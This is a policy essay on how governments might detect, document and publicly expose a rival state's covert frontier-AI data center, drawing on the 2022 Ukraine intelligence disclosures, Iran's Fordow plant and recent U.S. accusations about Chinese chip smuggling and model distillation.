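A Chinese construction site shows how easily people can read a secret AI program into evidence that fits several explanations. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. According to Asia Times's summary of the report, at least 100 cranes were working across five square kilometers, and military experts expected the complex to include fortified bunkers for the country's leaders. Intelligence analysts had reportedly nicknamed it Beijing Military City.

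Even the military purpose of the Beijing complex was disputed. Hsu Yen-chi, a Taiwanese researcher, thought it was probably an administrative complex or a large training center. UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* reports that some experts doubted whether the ground was suitable for bunkers.

The suggestion that Beijing Military City might hide an AI project seems to come from Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He argued in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could conceal a data center for building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The post probably first appeared in the China-Russia Report, a newsletter he edits. It mentions his appearance on the War on the Rocks podcast episode *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race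 with China?*, released on 14 August 2025, so he probably wrote the post around then or soon after.

Webster pointed to the size of the complex, its heavy security, signs of underground construction, room to expand and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water. ChatGPT generated the picture of excavators at the top of his post. A military headquarters would also be large, guarded and partly underground. If these features are about as likely without a secret data center as with one, they are only weak evidence of one. Webster said he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

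He added that a government committed to such a program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, but it only explains why the theory could be right despite a lack of evidence, and gives no reason to believe it. Matt Lee made the same complaint about the Russian atrocity video.

Webster also argued that a single enormous campus would suit the work because chips that are far apart take longer to communicate. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. If they are right about distributed training, the size of the complex is even weaker evidence. An unusually large power supply or a delivery of AI chips would be more informative, since a headquarters would have much less use for either.

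### A hypothetical site of 100,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose Washington finds that a rival government has an unannounced data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would have slightly more computing capacity than Horinger, a publicly documented data center, and about 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch puts at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At Horinger's prices it would have cost about $8 billion, and it would draw between 85 and 210 megawatts, depending on the chips. Since data centers of this size are already publicly known, the site would be notable mainly for its secrecy.

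The table lists the evidence Washington might have of a covert AI program. The ratings are inferences, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent from the months before the invasion of Ukraine.

| Evidence | What it would prove | Could outsiders check it? | Cost of releasing it | Nearest Ukrainian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data center exists | Yes, with commercial images of the same place | Low, if commercial images replace secret ones | Commercial photographs of Russian camps |
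| Power data | The site is running, and roughly how large it is | Partly: substations are visible, meter readings are not | Moderate, since the utility would look for the leak | Blood supplies and field hospitals, signs of real preparation |
| Chip-purchase records | Who bought the chips, and how many | Often, if the seller cooperates | Low for company records, high for stolen ones | The count of 100 battalion tactical groups |
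| Staff testimony | What the site is for, and who ordered it | Only if the witness can speak openly | Very high for an informant still inside, lower for one safely abroad | A "human source in the Kremlin", whose existence is disputed |
| Intercepts | What managers and officials say they are doing | Hardly, since the accuser could forge or misread them | High, since the targets would change how they communicate | Military orders that made little sense without an invasion |
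| A stolen model | What the program has already built | Experts could test its abilities, but not easily prove who made it | Very high: it exposes the theft and could spread a dangerous system | None: Avril Haines denies that the agencies simply found the war plans |

The evidence that outsiders could check most easily shows only that the site exists. Evidence about its purpose is hard to check, and releasing it could expose intelligence sources. The U.S. government had the same problem in 2022. Outsiders could see the Russian camps in commercial satellite images, but they had little way to check the U.S. claim that Russia was planning a fake video as a pretext for invasion.

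A calculation with invented numbers shows why more photographs of a suspected site would add little to the case against it. A foreign minister is 95% sure that the site exists. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a site like this is building frontier AI, and a 60% chance that such work would break a promise or threaten her country. Multiplying the three gives about a 29% chance that the whole accusation is true. Perfect photographs would raise that to 30%. A convincing witness who raised her estimate that the site is building frontier AI from 50% to 90% would bring it to 51%. But if the accused had signed an agreement that banned undeclared sites, she would not need the other two judgments, and the photographs she has already seen would leave her 95% sure of a violation.

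Chip records would help most when combined with the images. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips. A record of such a purchase would identify the buyer but not show how the chips were used. If Washington could match a large order to the secret site, it would know which chips were inside and could narrow its estimate of the site's power considerably. It might also learn that the buyer was a weapons institute rather than a hospital network, which would be some evidence of the site's purpose.

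A witness could describe the program's purpose directly. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programs are relatively simple to set up, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably employ enough builders, engineers and researchers for one of them to talk. But many would know only their own part of the project; an electrician, for example, could confirm the power supply without knowing what the chips were for.

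A stolen model seems to be the strongest evidence because experts could run it and see what it does, but they would still have to rule out that the United States had built it. A copy of a system already on sale would prove only that someone had copied it. If the model was more capable than anything public, American laboratories would be among the few places that might have made it, and a suspicious government would notice this. The United States could let a few foreign experts test the model under supervision, or submit it confidentially to an inspectorate if one existed, without publishing it.

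Washington would probably do best to publish the location and commercial images first and ask the other government to explain the site, because its answer could be checked. If it said the building was an aluminum smelter, the images might show that it was lying. If it said the building was a data center for commercial services, reporters could look for the customers. A tour for foreign diplomats would confirm that the chips were there but not what they had been used for the week before. The government could also reasonably refuse a tour, since states keep military and commercial computers secret for legitimate reasons too.

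### How algorithmic progress shrinks the site that matters

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable system with less computing power. A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would therefore have to keep lowering its limit on computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them cap the number of operations in a training run, at limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

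The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three of those limits. It assumes that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training runs at 40% of that speed.

| Site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
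| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |

If the danger begins at 10^27 operations, only sites with roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents or more matter much, and satellites have a good chance of finding those. If it begins at 10^24, a site with 1,000 could reach that threshold in a month, and Clymer's program missed every site it tested near that size.

How soon this happens depends on the pace of progress. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a task that now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 10,000 in a little over three years. If it fell by two-thirds every year, the same reduction would take about two years. Both rates are illustrative. More efficient chips would also bring it sooner. A 10-megawatt building could hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2's.

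Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government that wanted to match the best systems would therefore need an ever larger site, which would be easier to find, but one that wanted a particular dangerous ability could wait until a smaller site was enough. An accuser would have to know which goal its rival had before it could say how worrying a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents was.

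Research on better algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. According to the analysis, researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He considers that amount of computing power effectively undetectable, but adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret program would therefore eventually need a bigger site, but perhaps only after doing much of its research.

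Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of this research. A program that needed fewer chips would leave less for satellites to photograph, and if it also needed fewer researchers, fewer people could report it.

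## Whether disclosure could unite governments against a covert AI program

Suppose Washington has sound evidence that a rival government is secretly building frontier AI at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Publishing that evidence would achieve little unless other governments then acted. Almost nobody has argued in print for or against using the 2022 declassification strategy in this way, so the arguments on both sides are mostly inferences from the Ukraine case, research on AI agreements, and what American officials have alleged about Chinese AI since 2025.

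### What publication might achieve

An early warning could do more against a secret AI program than it did against Russia's army, because the program would have to keep obtaining chips, memory and spare parts. Russia already had its tanks by the winter of 2021, and sanctions could not take them away. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American maker of the Claude models, attributes the most advanced chips to firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If those five governments believed the warning, they could tighten exports without waiting for a United Nations vote.

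This leverage shrinks as the accused country makes more of its own chips. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90% or more.

Disclosure would also give governments time to prepare. In December 2021 an American "tiger team" from several agencies began meeting three times a week to plan for a Russian attack, according to the Taipei Times. A similar team could draft joint export controls and agree on what to do if the accused refused to explain the site. A training run of 10^27 operations would take about nine and a half months at a site of this size, so a warning during construction might leave a year or more. In the Ukrainian campaign, less than three months passed between the first big release of intelligence and the invasion.

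Publishing the intelligence would also reach people a private warning cannot, including the program's own staff. Some Russian soldiers arrived at the border in 2022 without knowing they were about to fight, and engineers at a secret data center might likewise believe they were building a commercial service. Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare that joining a covert AI project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders, and encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The leaders' appeal would be more persuasive if they named a site.

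Finally, exposure could create pressure for an inspection. The closest precedent is probably Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France jointly announced that Iran was building it in secret. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew. Inspectors visited within about a month, and in November the IAEA's board rebuked Iran with Russian and Chinese support. The Security Council imposed tougher sanctions the following June, though by then Iran had also begun enriching uranium to a higher level. Iran finished the plant anyway and was using it by early 2012.

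Fordow shows that a joint accusation about a hidden technical program can win over governments that usually side with the accused. But the three leaders could point to a treaty and to inspectors whom Iran had already agreed to admit, and no such treaty or inspectors exist for AI.

### What American officials have alleged about Chinese AI

Since 2025, American officials have accused Chinese companies mainly of obtaining banned chips and copying American models. These accusations are the closest test of whether the United States can rally other governments with intelligence about a rival's AI. However, they are not about a covert program, since they mostly concern companies that offer their models openly.

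Officials have mostly asked listeners to accept their claims about chips without evidence. According to Asia Times, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to get high-end Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia and would probably keep helping China's military. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew this, but said DeepSeek would probably remove the technical traces. Ned Price had similarly explained why a fake Russian video might never appear, and both explanations left outsiders with no evidence to look for.

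The Chinese embassy responded by complaining about American export controls and an overly broad idea of national security, the Deccan Herald reported. Nvidia declined to comment, but two months earlier it had called a press report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but a foreign minister looking for a reason to wait could still quote the company.

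In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a more specific charge under his own name. In a post on X, he accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of using more such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Reporters could follow up the country and the type of chip, but they would have had more trouble confirming what the chips were for, since the charge described that use only as "likely".

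Most of the evidence that outsiders could test came from elsewhere. In January the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary about DeepSeek's military ties, citing a think tank's study of Chinese military procurement records. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, a claim a court can examine. In November CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026).

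The second charge concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In early 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, Newsday notes. A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios named no companies in his April 2026 White House memo on the subject, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* observed soon afterward that the debate still rested on disclosures by the American labs that said they had been targets.

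On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went much further in a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and the American models each had used. The agencies alleged, for example, that Moonshot had distilled 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also described how the companies disguised their requests. American labs could compare those descriptions with their own records, which foreign governments do not have.

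The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly points out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. Anyone accusing a state of backing a secret program would need to prove that the state directed it, or at least supported it.

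China's foreign ministry called the September claims "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. In September it called distillation a normal practice and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times. The argument that everybody does it is probably more useful with other countries than the denial, because they can agree with it and still accept every fact in the advisory.

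The State Department sought help abroad with a cable of 24 April that told diplomats around the world to raise the issue with their foreign counterparts, and a separate message went to Beijing, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. Many Western and some Asian governments had barred their officials from using DeepSeek, but Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* attributes those bans to worries about data privacy. By early December 2026, no allied government appears to have publicly joined the accusation or penalized a company for distillation.

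Only the three American agencies signed the September advisory. In August 2025, under the same president, agencies from 13 countries had signed an advisory on Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks. Allies had more reason to join that one, because the hackers had attacked networks in many countries, whereas distillation mostly hurts a few American companies. The comparison suggests allies would join an accusation about a covert AI program only if they saw the program as a danger to themselves.

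The United States itself has been slow to act. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from restricting exports to DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi Jinping. Volodymyr Zelensky asked why Washington sent so few weapons if it believed its own warnings, and allies could now ask a similar question about AI.

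### Proof that might never arrive

Russia's invasion proved the warnings right, and the harshest sanctions came only after it. A covert AI program might run for years without any event that so clearly confirmed the accusations. If nothing happened after an accusation, outsiders could not tell whether the program had stopped, been hidden better or never existed. The first unmistakable proof might be a system so powerful that export controls no longer mattered.

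But governments have punished hidden programs without such proof. The Security Council sanctioned Iran in December 2006 on the basis of inspectors' findings, although Iran had never tested a nuclear weapon. For AI, a coalition could agree in advance on lesser events that would trigger a response, such as a refusal to explain a suspected site or a large chip order traced to it. Skeptical governments would give up little by signing, just as skeptical NATO allies gave up little by agreeing to plan for an invasion they didn't expect.

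Governments could respond to a disclosure too slowly to stop a covert AI program. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, more than four years before the first UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear program. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete five training runs of 10^27 operations each.

### A program that may break no rule

The UN Charter already outlawed aggression in 2022, so a government with no stake in Ukraine could vote against Russia on principle. But no settled rule forbids a state from building frontier AI in secret.

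Even the narrower American accusations have this problem. Kratsios said Moonshot had broken American export rules, but Anthropic had written two months earlier that those rules cover the sale of chips and not remote access to them. On that reading, the rules would not cover chips that Moonshot only rented in Thailand. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the bill was still pending in the Senate in May. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that distillation might or might not violate American laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage.

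A government can stop selling chips even if no rule has been broken. The Soviet missiles in Cuba broke no treaty, but the Organization of American States still endorsed the blockade because its members felt threatened. Exposure can also help create a rule where none exists, as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program led governments to give the IAEA more power. These arguments should satisfy close allies and chip suppliers. The Brazilian or Indonesian government would probably ask what principle it was defending and whether that principle also applied to American companies.

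### An accuser in the same race

A skeptic can explain the American warnings about Chinese AI as an attempt to hold back a competitor. On the day the September advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". Anthropic, which supplied much of the public evidence about distillation, wants policies that would give American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months. The April cable warned other countries about the risks of using Chinese models, many of which compete with American products on price. China's commerce ministry made the skeptic's argument in September, accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Russia could not make an equivalent accusation in 2022, because the United States was not planning to invade Ukraine itself.

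Analysts also disagree about whether China's leaders want what American labs want. Chan told Congress that the leaders aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced systems. European analysts missed the invasion of Ukraine because they assumed that Putin reasoned as they did. Americans could make the same mistake and raise a false alarm if they took a secret military data center for a bid for superintelligence because they would build one for that purpose.

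Still, a competitor's accusation can be true, and a competitor knows best what to look for. States with nuclear weapons have led most campaigns against secret nuclear programs. Their hypocrisy was obvious and often resented, but many states without nuclear weapons joined them because another nuclear power would have made them less safe. A government accusing another of running a covert AI program could reduce the hypocrisy by proposing limits that would also bind its own laboratories.

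### Work that can move

A state whose secret site is exposed in the press can move the work elsewhere. According to the September advisory, Chinese companies that lost one route to an American model switched automatically to another. A finished model is even easier to move because it is a set of files. An exposed program could also rent chips in a country that does little to check who is using them.

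The chips themselves are harder to hide once everyone is looking. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw at least 85 megawatts, so to move them the owner would need another building with a similar power supply. Commercial satellites could photograph the trucks leaving, and the move would itself be evidence. It would also take months, and that delay might help the other side a great deal.

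Renting chips abroad depends on the host country, and governments such as Thailand's may not know who is using the chips. An accuser would rather have these governments in its coalition than most NATO members. A future agreement could also forbid some kinds of concealment. Scher notes that nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. These measures would not help much against a program that needed only 1,000 H100-equivalents.

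### Rivals who speed up

At the NATO briefing in November 2021, some allies feared that a strong response would provoke the invasion they hoped to prevent. A similar fear is better founded with AI, because a government that learns of a rival's secret program may conclude that it must not fall behind.

Chan sees a similar effect in China's response to American export controls. He thinks they slowed Chinese AI in the short run but drove Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips, which may leave it stronger later. Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that China's big chip programs began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. Although this dispute isn't about disclosure, it matters here because controls are the main measure an accuser would ask its allies to adopt.

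The risk may be smaller than it looks because the leading competitors are already moving fast. Chan puts the planned 2026 spending of the four largest American cloud companies at $650 billion, and another revelation about China might add little to that. Most other countries lack the chips to start a serious program quickly, so demanding limits may be their best response.

Much would depend on what the accuser asked for. Anthropic's paper uses reports of chip smuggling and distillation to argue for a larger American lead, and a foreign government that accepted this reasoning would want a lead of its own. If the accuser also offered mutual limits, that government would have an alternative to seeking a lead.

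### Raising trust in the accuser

The trust formula from the Ukrainian case shows how much a doubtful audience would discount the accusation. If a foreign government's trust in Washington, *t*, is 0.4, an accusation based on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 has a ratio of only 0.96/0.612, or about 1.6.

A government that first thought the accusation 20% likely would raise its estimate to 28%. The next table shows how that estimate changes if other states announce the same conclusion based on their own evidence of the same quality.

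| Who makes the accusation | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone (*t* = 0.4) | 1.6 | 28% |
| Three states, each with *t* = 0.4 | 3.9 | 49% |
| One state with *t* = 0.9 | 7.2 | 64% |
| The United States and the state with *t* = 0.9 | 11 | 74% |

Confirmation from one trusted state is more persuasive than confirmation from three distrusted ones. The best partner would be a government that has its own evidence and loses something by speaking, perhaps because it trades heavily with the accused state. Three governments repeating the same American briefing would tell others little more than one would.

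Commercial images require no trust but prove only that the site exists. A request to inspect the site could reveal more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government hiding a program would refuse a visit 95% of the time, and one with ordinary military or commercial secrets 60% of the time. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.6, again about 1.6.

If the accuser offered to open a comparable site of its own, it would look fairer, and the accused government's answer would be more informative, because an innocent government would have less reason to refuse. If an innocent government would then refuse only 20% of the time, the ratio for a refusal would rise to almost 5. Every government could see the refusal for itself.

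Governments are reluctant to demand inspections even when they have the right to. Scher notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. For AI, the accuser would have to invent the procedure during a crisis, so an offer of inspection would be more believable if both sides had already practiced the procedure on declared sites.

### Who would join in late 2026

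The Trump administration has given allies new reasons to be wary of American intelligence. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push Kyiv toward peace talks. In May, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. The council had recently contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies.

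The Dutch remarks mainly reflect worry about what Washington does with other countries' secrets. The Netherlands is especially important because it is home to ASML. The dismissals more directly affect whether allies would believe an accusation, because analysts who fear for their jobs may tell the president what he wants to hear. Allies that can see the raw intelligence would be less affected.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives a rough idea of who might join a coalition. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could run a secret program without breaking the agreement. The United States and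 China, the countries most likely to be accuser and accused, did not sign.

The call could still be useful as a meeting place. Much of the world would probably take a warning more seriously if France presented it from its own evidence than if it came from Washington, and French officials remember doubting American intelligence in 2021. But France would first have to find the evidence, and a data center in a distant country is harder for a medium-sized intelligence service to spy on than for the American agencies.

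A realistic coalition in late 2026 would therefore be small. It could include Britain, Canada and Australia, which would see most of the raw intelligence, and Japan, which has its own reasons to fear Chinese military power. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands control supplies that a program might need, but their companies would lose sales by withholding them. India, Brazil and the Gulf states would probably stay out unless the site threatened them directly. Even a small coalition would depend on the White House wanting to press the matter, and its treatment of DeepSeek before the Xi meeting suggests that it might trade the accusation for something else.

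### If the secret program were American

China has already accused the United States in return, with its commerce ministry saying in July that "many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026). As quoted there, the charge named no company and was even harder to check than Kratsios's post.

A more serious accusation would be that Washington was secretly building a system far beyond anything public. Outsiders already know little about the best American models. Lohn noted in April that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. American allies would probably assign Beijing a *t* even lower than 0.4, but Beijing could publish commercial images of an unannounced site as easily as Washington could.

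An insider's accusation would be more convincing than a foreign government's. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave reporters thousands of secret documents about American surveillance, including surveillance of allies. Brazil's president canceled a state visit to Washington, and Germany and Brazil sponsored a UN resolution on privacy. But Germany kept working with American intelligence, which it relied on to fight terrorism. Governments believed the documents but did little that would have lost them American help.

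They would probably treat a secret American AI program the same way. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle cut off American chip supplies, but Taiwan and most European countries depend on the United States for their defense. Congress and the courts might do more than any foreign coalition, since they can demand documents and question officials under oath.

A third country such as Switzerland or Singapore would be more believable than China, but it would have more to lose than a newspaper with an inside source, so it might prefer to pass its evidence to a reporter. If it spoke openly and asked to visit the site, Washington would probably refuse, citing military and commercial secrets. Unless the request included an offer to open a comparable site in exchange, other governments would learn as little from that refusal as from a Chinese one.
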